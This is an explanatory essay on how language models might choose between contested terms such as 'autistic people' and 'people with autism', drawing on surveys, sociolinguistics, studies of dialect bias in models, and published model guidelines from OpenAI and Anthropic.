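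The newer vocabulary for drug use is person-first, as in "person with a substance use disorder" instead of "addict". *There's a lot of people who love them* notes that several organisations have adopted it to respect the dignity of people who use drugs. Language about autism has changed in the opposite direction, so a model can't follow the newer convention by applying one grammatical rule to every condition.

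*Effect of Exposure to Visual Campaigns and Narrative Vignettes on Addiction Stigma* reports a randomised trial with health professionals. In the control group, 46% thought "addict" an appropriate word in a clinical setting and 81% accepted "substance abuse". Among those who saw the *Words Matter* campaign and read a patient's story, acceptance of each term was about 23 percentage points lower. The story seems to have mattered a good deal, since those who read it were 12 points less likely than those who saw only the campaign to say they would not want a neighbour with opioid use disorder. The trial shows that a campaign and a story can change what professionals say about words and patients, but it did not compare responses to patients described in different terms.

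*Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* examined 221 hospital encounters, many of which had stigmatising language in the doctors' notes. Patients with and without such language in their notes did not differ significantly in how often they started medication for addiction, left against medical advice or returned within 30 days, or in the cost of their care. This is weak evidence that wording is harmless, because the sample was small, the hospital had a strong addiction service, and most of the flagged language was the word "abuse" rather than a harsher term.

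Better wording could plausibly lead to better treatment, but these studies don't show that it does. The case for using the newer terms in a clinical note therefore rests mainly on official guidance and on courtesy to patients, who may read their own records.

### Who speaks for autistic people

The main objection to the argument that a group should choose its own name is that nobody clearly speaks for the group. Surveys are the obvious way to find out what its members want, but surveys on autism have produced conflicting results.

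In one study cited in *Social media shaping autism perception and identity*, 87% of autistic adults preferred identity-first language. In *Experiences of Autism Acceptance and Mental Health in Autistic Adults*, 62% did. But in a Dutch survey, *'Autistic person' or 'person with autism'?*, 68.3% of autistic adults preferred person-first language, to its authors' surprise. Among Dutch parents of autistic children, 82.5% did.

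The Dutch result may reflect the language, the country or the way the researchers found their participants, and these surveys can't separate the three. *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe* (Keating, Hickman and colleagues, 2022) said that academic studies had not yet covered autistic people outside the United Kingdom and Australia. The clearest evidence of professionals' preferences is that autism journal abstracts mostly use person-first wording, but authors may be following a journal's rules rather than their own preference.

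One reply from supporters of the newer convention is that, when writing to or about a particular person, a model should use the form that person prefers. The questionnaire in *Experiences of Autism Acceptance and Mental Health in Autistic Adults* asked each participant which form they preferred, then used it in the remaining questions.

When a text is about a group, supporters of the newer convention would use the term that most people in the group prefer, and give less weight to the preferences of parents and professionals. In English this currently favours "autistic people". In Dutch it favours the person-first form ("person with autism"), so a model translating a clinic's leaflet into Dutch should change the construction as well as the words. The rule also counts against "Latinx", which few Hispanic Americans use, so a model that follows it will sometimes use the established form.

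The majority rule also has problems. A 62% majority leaves more than a third of the group with wording they didn't choose. Surveys also miss people who can't complete a questionnaire, including some autistic people with intellectual disabilities. Their parents may be the only people able to report what they want, so it is hard to discount parents' views altogether.

A survey that recruits through autistic organisations will probably overstate support for the phrase "autistic people" among everyone with a diagnosis, because autistic people who prefer identity-first language tend to have a stronger autistic identity. The clinic's waiting room will also include adults who have come for an assessment and don't yet know whether either phrase describes them.

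## The case for following the user's signals

A model following either the established-form or the newer-form position would give every clinic the same wording unless somebody objected. Under a third position, the model looks for evidence of what the particular clinic and its readers expect, and asks if it finds none. A charity run by autistic people and a hospital's records department may request similar leaflets, and each knows its own readers better than the model does. In its guidance, OpenAI also tells its models to take context into account.

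### How people adjust to each other

People adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to, mostly without thinking about it. The social psychologist Howard Giles began developing a theory of this in the 1970s. *New directions for, and panaceas arising from, Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles, Markowitz and Clementson, 2025) describes the theory as explaining when, how and why people make these adjustments, and how others respond. Speakers converge when they move towards the other person's way of talking, often to win approval, and diverge when they move away from it to mark a difference.

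In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, the linguist Allan Bell describes a natural experiment he found in Auckland's radio news. Two stations belonged to the same public broadcaster and used the same newsreaders in the same studios, but the national station had a higher-status audience than the local one. Bell recorded four newsreaders on both stations and counted how often they pronounced the "t" in words like "writer" like the "d" in "rider", a pronunciation that New Zealanders associate with informality and American speech. All four did it more on the local station.

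The broadcaster, the studios and the mix of topics were the same, so Bell concluded that the audience explained the difference. He called this "audience design". The linguist Nikolas Coupland later objected that ruling out other explanations is an unsatisfactory way to establish this one. Coupland's own recordings offer more direct evidence because they include both sides of the conversation. In them, a travel agent in Cardiff used the informal "t" more with lower-class clients, who used it more themselves, and less with higher-class clients.

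People also converge on words. In 1996 the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark reported that people in separate conversations chose the same term for a common object only 10% of the time, but two people who kept discussing an object settled on one term. Partners who had said "loafer" to distinguish one shoe from others tended to keep saying it when no other shoe was left, even though "shoe" would have been enough. Brennan and Clark called these temporary agreements "conceptual pacts". If a user changes "people with autism" to "autistic people" in a first draft, a model that later switches back breaks such a pact.

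Models can reuse a partner's words. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) scored replies on how much new vocabulary they introduced, with lower scores meaning more reuse. People scored 0.76. The largest Llama 3 model scored 0.68 after pretraining alone and 0.73 after further training to follow instructions, so both versions reused slightly more than people did. A model can reuse a partner's words without the two agreeing on a term, though, and the full title of *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) ends with "just not with each other".

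A writer's usual wording doesn't always show what the writer wants. Bell uses the term "referee design" for cases where speakers borrow a group's language to associate themselves with it. A clinic whose staff all say "people with autism" might want its leaflet to say "autistic people" because patients have asked for that wording.

### Which signals deserve most weight

Signals differ in how directly they bear on the choice of wording. From strongest to weakest, they are:

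1. An explicit request, such as "use identity-first language throughout".
2. A person's statement about themselves, such as "I'm autistic" or "I have autism".
3. The document's audience and house style, which a system prompt, a style guide or an earlier leaflet may reveal.
4. The user's own wording in the request.
5. A guess about the user's preferences from their dialect, name, age or other demographic clues.

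When a user explicitly asks for certain wording, the model has nothing to infer. The way users describe themselves is nearly as clear a signal, but it applies only to them, so a user who says "I have autism" has not chosen the wording for a leaflet about other people. An organisation's house style ranks above the user's wording because the organisation has usually chosen it for its readers, while the user may have typed the first phrase that came to mind.

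A demographic guess needs two uncertain steps. The model has to infer the user's group from some clue, then infer the user's preference from the group. Even if it guessed correctly that a user was autistic, it would often get the preference wrong, because autistic adults disagree about the wording.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, used system prompts that told the model to use the information participants had given but not to speculate further about them. It cites earlier research in which such speculation led to stereotyping and pigeonholing. Guessing may also fail to produce the intended adaptation. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that models that take spoken input could adapt to a user's gender when somebody stated it, but made little use of demographic cues in the voice.

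A model can follow the conventions a user has already used, but inferring the user's other conventions from them is guesswork. If a request contains "colour" and "organise", the model has good reason to reply in British spelling, because the user has used it. Those spellings are poor evidence of which term the user would use for disabled people.

### What models infer from dialect

Researchers have studied dialect more closely than most other clues, and their results are a good reason to keep it at the bottom of the ranking. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts asked for health, salary and legal advice in cases where the user's race and gender should make no difference. The researchers signalled race through a first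 name, a past conversation, an explicit label, or a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect many Black Americans speak.

If the models were responding to race itself, the four cues should have changed the answers in much the same way. The changes produced by names and explicit labels correlated fairly strongly, at about 0.84, but those produced by dialect correlated least with the other cues, at about 0.49. With the same cue, answers to Black and white users shifted almost identically (0.98), so how the researchers signalled race mattered more than which race they signalled. A model that seems to adapt to a community may therefore be reacting to a few features of the text. Tonneau and colleagues also point out that not all AAVE speakers are Black and not all Black people speak AAVE.

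Dialect can also trigger stereotypes in models. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences that expressed the same meaning in AAVE and standard American English, and compared how likely the models were to describe each speaker with various adjectives. Most of the models linked AAVE with adjectives that were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the researchers named the speaker's race, the associations were more favourable. Training on human feedback widened this gap, because it improved what models said openly about race but left their hidden associations with dialect in place.

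Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the method to Nigerian English. They put 260 sentences into four varieties and asked ten open-weight (downloadable) models to describe each speaker as a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. Overall, the models linked negative adjectives to AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin more than to standard American English. They were about 20% more likely, for instance, to attach a negative adjective to a prospective tenant who spoke Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, attracted fewer negative adjectives than standard American English.

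These effects are small, at 0.18 standard deviations for AAVE and 0.12 for Pidgin. They are only modestly larger than those that appeared when the speakers merely preferred different colours. Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, so some of the effect may be confusion over unfamiliar text. The agreement between models is more convincing. All ten linked AAVE with more negative adjectives for roommates, and nine did for neighbours. But Abdullah and Orji measured probabilities and didn't test whether a model would turn anyone down for a flat.

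Telling a model which dialect it is reading may not reduce its dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that naming the dialect increased the bias, contrary to earlier work. It proposes training models to give similar scores to the same message written in two dialects.

None of these studies tested a choice between competing terms such as "autistic people" and "people with autism". But they do show that a model choosing its terms by dialect would be relying on inconsistent and often unflattering associations. The user might also notice this. In a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues, which Abdullah and Orji summarise, native speakers of less prestigious varieties of English found replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more stereotyping and condescending than speakers of standard varieties did.

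### When a signal should change the choice

A short calculation shows how strong a signal has to be before it changes the wording. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose a model is drafting a message to one reader, and p is the chance that this reader expects the newer form. The older form causes 3 units of annoyance if the reader expects the newer one, and the newer form causes 1 unit if the reader expects the older one. The form the reader expects causes none. On average, the older form causes 3p units of annoyance and the newer form causes 1 − p, so the newer form is better when p is greater than 1/4.

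Suppose p, the probability that the reader expects the newer form, starts at 0.30. The average penalty is 0.90 for using the older form and 0.70 for using the newer one, so the model should use the newer form even though this reader probably expects the older one.

Suppose the reader is also the user, and writes the older form in the request. Assume that people who expect the older form are four times as likely to write it as people who expect the newer one. The odds that the user expects the newer form then fall from 0.30 to 0.70 to 0.30 to 2.80, which makes p equal to 0.30 divided by 3.10, or about 0.10. The expected loss is now about 0.29 for the older form and 0.90 for the newer one, so the older form becomes the better choice.

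At the clinic, the user is an employee and the readers are patients, so the employee's wording is weaker evidence of what the readers expect. If that wording is only 1.2 times as likely when the readers expect the older form as when they expect the newer one, p falls to 0.26 and the newer form is still narrowly the better choice. The ratio would have to be about 1.3 for the older form to be better.

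The same figures show when to ask. If the user knows what the reader expects, answering a question removes the remaining loss, which is 0.70 at the start but only 0.29 once the user has written the older form. If the time and patience a question takes are equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the model should ask in the first case and write without asking in the second.

The result depends as much on how harmful each mistake is as on the signal. Somebody who thinks unfamiliar wording does more harm than dated wording could swap the 3 and the 1, and the model would then use the newer form only if p were above 3/4. Following signals therefore doesn't avoid the argument between the established form and the newer one, because the model still needs a view on which mistake is worse.

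### Whether models know what a community expects

A signal helps only if the model can interpret it. When a user says that a text is for readers in Vietnam, the signal is clear, but the model still needs information about how Vietnamese expectations differ from other people's.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested this kind of knowledge. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party. They then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

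The models were good at estimating which behaviour people generally accept. Within a society, their estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87. But the differences they estimated between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. They also often misjudged which societies were stricter about a given scenario, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33. GPT-5 did much better on kissing (0.62) than on talking (0.07), perhaps because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over behaviour that some find vulgar.

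Asking in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and the correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The models' answers also differed more between societies, which removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation. But when the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, the extra variation matched the survey more closely in only two of the models.

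Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because both used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the measured differences between them, whether the question was in English or Arabic. So a request written in Arabic is weak evidence of which local manners apply, and even naming the country may not be enough for a model to get them right.

When Eriksson and colleagues did not specify a society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were slightly closer to its estimates for Australia. But the models' default answers were not unusually close to what Americans had said in the survey.

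The models were also poor at detecting change. For 26 societies, the researchers compared the survey with one from about twenty years earlier and asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56% of the scenarios. Three of the models got the direction right for only 46 to 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 65%.

The survey is an imperfect measure because about 70% of participants were students, the samples did not represent whole countries, and it concerned behaviour rather than terminology. Still, a model should trust a style guide or a recent leaflet from the community over its own impression of what that community expects. Everyday manners in the United States may be an exception, because an earlier study found that models estimated American norms more accurately than most of the American participants did.

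### Readers outside the conversation

In *Language style as audience design* (1984), Bell argued that speakers adapt mainly to the person they are addressing, and less to others who are listening. One Hawaiian creole speaker, for example, shifted markedly towards standard English when addressing a researcher, but only half as much when the researcher was merely present. A chatbot that behaved the same way would adapt mostly to the user. That would be a mistake when a clinic employee asks for a patient leaflet, because the clinic is addressing its patients. The employee's wording should count only as evidence of what patients expect.

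An explicit request can also conflict with the wishes of someone the text describes. For example, a manager might ask for a staff announcement that uses a transgender employee's former name. Supporters of following the user's signals need an exception that gives people's statements about themselves priority over anyone else's request about how to name them.

Mixed audiences are harder, since a leaflet has the same wording for every reader. The calculation still works if p stands for the share of readers who expect the newer form, but it minimises only the average harm. If most local organisations have similar readers, they will all choose the same form, and the same minority will dislike the wording every time. Letters are easier, because a clinic can describe each patient the way they prefer if it has recorded their preference.

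### Adapting without flattering

A model that copies a user's vocabulary may seem sycophantic, as if it were telling the user what they want to hear. Giles and a colleague found in 1979 that listeners can react badly to a speaker who adapts too far to their way of speaking, because it may strike them as patronising or ingratiating. A model that imitates the dialect of a user's message runs the same risk.

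To avoid flattering users, a model should let their signals change its wording but not the facts it reports. Suppose one user writes "people with autism", another writes "autistic people", and both ask which term autistic adults prefer. The model should give both the same account of the surveys, including the Dutch one that found the opposite preference. It should not tell each user that their own term is the popular one.

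Another danger is that a model can take contested terms as a sign of the user's politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examines whether ChatGPT's answers differ with the political orientation it infers. The paper calls this kind of adjustment implicit personalisation, and warns that it reduces people to "feature vectors" and can make existing biases worse. A user who writes "pregnant people" has given the model a reason to use that phrase in the draft, but not to change its advice on taxes.

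Even a model that adapts carefully to users can leave them unaware of how others write. Someone whose colleagues, newspapers and friends all use one form may not know that another exists, or may think that only cranks use it. If the model always follows that person's wording, they may first learn of the disagreement when a reader complains. This matters little in a note to a like-minded colleague, but a leaflet will reach people outside the user's circle. A good human editor would mention the disagreement before the leaflet was printed.

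The position also leaves a gap in cases like the clinic's request, which contains no signal in favour of either form. The model can ask, but it still needs a default for when the employee doesn't know what the patients prefer, or when an automated system is producing hundreds of leaflets overnight and nobody is available to ask.

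## The case for neutral wording and for saying that usage is divided

When nothing indicates which form the clinic wants and nobody is available to ask, a model can write a leaflet that uses neither. It can address readers as "you", write "adults on the autism spectrum" where it has to name them, and tell the employee that usage is divided. Supporters of this position think a model serving people on every side of a dispute shouldn't take a side through its choice of words.

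### Staying out of the dispute

Patients can't choose the model that drafts their hospital's leaflets the way they can choose a newspaper for its opinions. If the model writes "pregnant people", some patients will conclude that the hospital has taken a position on gender, and if it writes "pregnant women", others will conclude that it has taken the opposite one. The hospital may have no position. "If you are pregnant" avoids the problem, and few readers will notice that the wording was chosen to be neutral.

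A model that uses neutral wording also doesn't have to predict which form will prevail. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose." A model that promotes one of two competing terms to millions of readers makes a small decision of that kind, though the warning isn't about vocabulary.

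The earlier calculation for the user's signals can include neutral wording as a third option. In that calculation, the older form causes an average of 3p units of annoyance and the newer form causes 1 − p, where p is the chance that the reader expects the newer form. Suppose neutral wording causes every reader 0.5 units of annoyance because it is a little longer or vaguer. (This number is also illustrative.) Neutral wording is then the best choice when p is between 1/6 and 1/2, because 3p and 1 − p are both above 0.5 in that range.

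The model should therefore use neutral wording at the starting point of p = 0.30, then switch to the older form once the reader has used it and p has fallen to about 0.10.

A neutral phrase is also never worth using if it annoys everyone by more than 0.75, because the better of the two contested forms causes an average annoyance of at most 0.75. That maximum occurs when p is 1/4. The case for neutral wording is therefore strongest when the model doesn't know what readers expect and an easy alternative exists.

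### Ways to avoid or disclose the choice

The simplest technique is to rephrase the sentence so that it doesn't need a noun for the group. "This service supports autistic adults" can become "You can use this service if you are 18 or over and have an autism diagnosis." This works well in leaflets, letters and forms, which usually address the reader, but less well in a report about a group, where the writer needs a noun. "Adults on the autism spectrum" is a common substitute, but it still puts the person before the condition, so readers who dislike person-first language may not find it neutral.

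A writer can also describe a thing instead of labelling it. "Maria Lopez chairs the committee" avoids choosing between "chairwoman" and "chairperson". In 2013 the AP stopped calling people "illegal immigrants" but did not adopt "undocumented". It told writers to use "illegal" only for an action, such as entering a country illegally. Similarly, a model can write that a bill would ban most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, which also tells readers more than its supporters' name for it, a "heartbeat bill".

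Another option is to give both terms once, as in "mpox (monkeypox)". This is most useful when readers may need to recognise or search for the other name. The leaflet could say near the top, "We use 'autistic people' here, but some people prefer 'people with autism'." One term still has to come first and appear in the rest of the text, because repeating both would make the leaflet hard to read.

Finally, the model can leave the document as it is and add a note for the user, such as "I've written 'autistic adults'. Some of your readers may prefer 'adults with autism', and I can change it throughout." The employee can act on this in seconds, and patients never see it. When an automated system produces hundreds of leaflets overnight, a note on each would be useless, so the model should raise the question once with whoever set up the job.

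When a model avoids a contested term without comment, it hides that there was a choice. That is fine for a routine letter. For a leaflet that a clinic will print and use for years, the model should tell the employee about the choice, since the clinic may have a good reason to prefer one of the contested terms.

### Anthropic's preference for neutral terms

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks Claude to use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones where possible. This directly supports neutral wording but leaves open which terms count as politically loaded. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" clearly count. The two autism terms don't divide people by party, so a model could reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't cover them. The words "where possible" also give no guidance when every available term belongs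 to one side.

Other parts of the constitution support following the user's signals. Askell and colleagues want Claude to notice "background desiderata", which are standards that users hold but might not think to mention. For example, someone who writes code in one programming language probably doesn't want the answer in another. Likewise, someone whose draft says "people with autism" throughout probably doesn't want a new paragraph that says "autistic people". Claude should also respect the reasonable product decisions of companies that deploy it, which would normally include a house style, without asking for justification.

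The constitution also describes a "strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior". This prior concerns when Claude should act on its own initiative, so it doesn't support favoring the established form when Claude words a text.

### OpenAI's defaults

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Instructions often don't explicitly address contested wording, and several of the Spec's defaults apply to it.

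One new default is to follow the social and professional norms of the setting. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that GPT should do this because its work affects the people who appear in it and the people who rely on it, as well as the user. This default supports the established form, "people with autism", in a journal whose authors use it, and "autistic people" in an NHS England document. Concern for the people who appear in the work also gives some support to the newer form where they have asked for it.

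Under the default, when the norms of the setting allow several reasonable approaches, GPT should briefly explain the important trade-offs if there is reason to think the user would want to compare them. This supports telling the user that usage is divided in some cases, though not all. The default doesn't settle what to do when the norms themselves are changing.

A new passage on context in OpenAI's Model Spec mostly supports following the user's signals. According to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), GPT should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear or sensitive, GPT should state its assumption or ask. So if an employee once asked for "autistic people" in a letter, GPT should not assume they want that wording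 in every later document, and a house style in the system prompt outranks a guess based on old conversations.

The passage also requires GPT to consider who will read the text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told GPT that she is pregnant, and GPT must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, if an employee has told a model that he is autistic, the model should not add a note to the leaflet giving his autism as the reason for the wording.

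GPT should also approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask GPT for a particular perspective, but that GPT should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. This supports neutral wording. OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, and GPT's style should now adapt to what people prefer.

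These two rules can conflict, because a contested term can be both a matter of style and a sign of the writer's perspective. GPT can pick up "pregnant people" from the user's habits if the term is style, but the user has to ask for it if it expresses a perspective. A sensible reading is that repeating a term the user has used is style, while introducing a loaded term the user has avoided is taking a perspective.

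An earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025), explains why a company would set such defaults. A model could in theory work out from broad principles how neutral to be in a political discussion, but its behaviour would be less predictable. Two clinics could make the same request for a leaflet and get different wording for no apparent reason. Many of the defaults are only "guidelines", though, which context can override without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks GPT to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

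Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 version is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for contested wording, where models mostly need help with those cases. Two examples about the same leaflet, one where a note is appropriate and one where it is unwelcome, would be more useful than another statement of principle.

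### How companies measure even-handedness

These documents describe intended behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Some tests measure how closely models follow such rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents one for OpenAI's Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) tests 16 models against three sets of published rules. In *SpecEval*'s main analysis, each model grades its own answers against its developer's rules. This is a reasonable check of consistency, but a model that wrongly treats a term as neutral in its answers will probably make the same mistake when it grades them.

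Other tests measure political even-handedness directly. In November 2025 Anthropic published one with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair were for the same kind of task from opposing political sides, such as an essay for a Democratic policy and another for a Republican one. A model then judged whether both requests got equally thorough and willing help. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. All four models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the ranking.

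A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and others politically charged. The test covered five kinds of bias. One was "user invalidation", which includes putting a user's own phrase in scare quotes, so the test covered wording to some extent. OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed more bias on charged ones, particularly those with a strong liberal slant.

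A model could do well on either test and still favour one side's vocabulary. It might write two equally good essays, one for stricter immigration laws and one against, and use "undocumented immigrants" in both. A direct test of wording would use pairs of requests that are identical except for the contested term, and count how often the model keeps each term, replaces it or comments on it. If a model replaced "illegal immigrants" in 40% of drafts and "undocumented immigrants" in 2%, it would be taking a side.

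### Neutrality in US federal purchasing

In the United States, neutrality is also a condition for selling language models to the federal government. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

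The exception lets a model use "pregnant people" when a federal employee asks for it. A vendor that made the phrase its default could perhaps defend that choice by publishing the instruction where users could see it, but a hidden instruction would be much harder to defend.

The order takes a position in some of these disputes. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and cites as a problem a model that said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A cautious vendor would conclude that newer terms for race and gender are riskier than older ones, although an older term can also express a judgement.

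The White House budget office followed with guidance in December 2025 that tells agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to obtain documentation from vendors, such as model cards (summaries of how a model works and how it performed in tests). Vendors must also give users a way to report output that breaks the principles. Neither the order nor the guidance lists approved words, so vendors still have to judge which terms are neutral. The rules cover only what federal agencies buy, so they don't apply to a private clinic's leaflet. They also don't stop an agency from requiring its own names, such as "Gulf of America".

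### Where neutral wording fails

Some disputes have no neutral option. In Northern Ireland, nationalists generally call one city Derry and unionists call it Londonderry. The BBC's style is to write "Londonderry" at first mention and "Derry" afterwards, which uses both names but still puts one first. A writer also has to choose whether to capitalize "black", and a model translating a letter into French often has to choose between the formal and informal words for "you". In such cases the model needs one of the other three answers.

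Avoiding a term can also offend people. Suppose a reference letter for a transgender woman repeats her surname in every sentence and never says "she". Other readers may not notice, but she probably will, and may take it as a refusal to use her pronouns. Someone who says "I'm autistic" may also feel corrected by a reply about "people on the spectrum". When a person's preference is known, following it is more respectful than using neutral wording.

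A neutral phrase can also leave out something the reader needs to know. Strengers and colleagues made this objection to the gender-neutral headline about housework. A medical letter that says "your liver condition" to avoid both the old and the new name of the disease may be polite, but the patient can't look up the diagnosis. "Refugee" and "asylum seeker" have different legal meanings, so a model that replaces both with "new arrivals" could mislead someone about their rights.

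Saying that usage is divided can be misleading too. It is accurate for the autism terms in English, but it would be absurd for "Negro", which very few people would defend, and it poorly describes "Latinx", which few Hispanic Americans use. A note should therefore say roughly how usage divides and among whom. "Most autistic adults in several English-language surveys preferred 'autistic', but a large minority didn't" is more useful than "opinions differ".

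### Whether to comment on a user's wording

When a user asks for a leaflet, adding a note about wording can easily conflict with guidance from both OpenAI and Askell and colleagues, especially if the note implies that the user's own term was a mistake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's guidance is that GPT must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults and not to help in a "hedge-everything" way.

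Askell and colleagues also give a reason not to require a note about divided usage every time. They worry, for example, that a model that learned to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, even when this didn't help the person, might come to care more about "covering myself" than about that person's needs. Requiring a model to always mention divided usage could have the same effect, and users would soon stop reading the notes.

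However, saying nothing does a disservice to a user who doesn't know that a term is contested. Under the constitution, if Claude is fixing one bug in a user's code and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. A contested term isn't an error like a bug, but the model can take the same approach by keeping the user's term, mentioning the dispute and leaving the decision to the user.

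A note is worth adding when all of these are true:

- People other than the user will read the text, and some of them are likely to care about the term.
- The user doesn't seem to have made a deliberate choice already.
- The user can still change the wording.

A clinic leaflet that has not yet been printed meets all three conditions, as does a job advertisement that uses a title many applicants would find dated. The note should be a sentence or two long and come after the finished draft, so that the user can ignore it. It should also be the same whichever form the user chose, because a model that questions "people with autism" but not "autistic people" is promoting the second form.

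It is better for a model not to mention that usage is divided when it is working on a private message, a quotation or a text whose house style already specifies the term, or when users are describing themselves.

The model should also stop raising the question of wording once the user has answered it. If the clinic employee reads the note and keeps "adults with autism", the model should use that wording for the rest of the leaflet and not bring the question up again when the employee asks for a shorter version.

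## Can anyone tell midway which convention will prevail?

Choosing between "people with autism" and "autistic people" would be easier for a model if it knew which term would prevail. A clinic that used "autistic people" now would only be a little early if the term were certain to become standard, but it would do better to wait if the term were certain to fade.

Most linguists doubt that anyone can predict which convention will prevail. Sanchez-Stockhammer, in *Can we predict linguistic change?*, collects their reasons and some failed predictions, such as Noah Webster and Henry Sweet's expectation that British and American English would become mutually unintelligible. William Labov, a founder of the study of change in progress, called language change "irrational, violent, and unpredictable". Van de Velde, in *On regularity and predictability in language change*, is more hopeful and compares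 linguistics with physics, which can predict the path of something already moving but not when and where a new movement will begin. Sigurðardóttir (2024), in *Predicting the propagation of language change using regular time series*, notes that such optimism is recent and relies on a pattern called the S-curve.

### The S-curve

A successful change usually starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down as it nears completion. Labov attributes this pattern to people picking up a newer form from others who use it. At first, hardly anyone encounters the newer form. Contact between users of the two forms is greatest around the midpoint, and near the end few people are left to switch.

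The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p is the newer form's share at time t, t₀ is the year in which it reaches 50%, and k is the growth rate. The formula is easier to use with odds, the newer form's share divided by the established form's share, which multiply by e^k every year. Growing from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81)/k years. At a growth rate of 0.2 a year, that is 4.39/0.2, or about 22 years. Growing from 1% to 10% would already have taken 12 years.

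Real changes vary widely in speed. Nevalainen (*Descriptive adequacy of the S-curve model in diachronic studies of language change*, 2015) describes how "you" replaced "ye" as the subject of a sentence in English correspondence in less than a century, while "rises" took more than two centuries to replace "riseth". Of 14 historical changes that she and a colleague had studied, 12 followed an S-curve to some extent.

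That good record doesn't show that the curve can predict which form will prevail, because historians of language mostly study changes that caught on. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses a result that makes this problem worse. Even if forms rise and fall purely by chance, averaging only the cases in which the newer form took over by a given date also produces an S-curve. A smooth historical curve is therefore weak evidence that anything was driving the change, or that an observer could have predicted it.

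### Comparing the young with the old

Drawing an S-curve takes decades of records. In the early 1960s, Labov instead compared people of different ages at one moment. If adults largely keep the speech they grew up with, a 70-year-old's speech shows how people talked about fifty years earlier. Linguists call this the "apparent time" method.

Labov first used this method on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, where some people had begun to pronounce the vowel in "out" and "house" with the tongue in a more central position. On his index, the pronunciation scored 22 among islanders over 75 and rose with each younger group, to 88 among those aged 31 to 45. Dialect researchers had recorded almost no trace of it on the island in the 1930s, which confirmed that the age pattern reflected a real change. But the score for people aged 14 to 30 was only 46, so extrapolating from the older groups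 would have given the wrong prediction for them. Labov found that the pronunciation was associated with loyalty to the island, and many of the youngest had not yet decided whether to stay.

A gap between young and old can also exist when a convention isn't changing. Teenagers may use a form and give it up when they start work, as every generation before them did. Linguists call this age-grading, and they can't distinguish it from a change in progress with a single survey.

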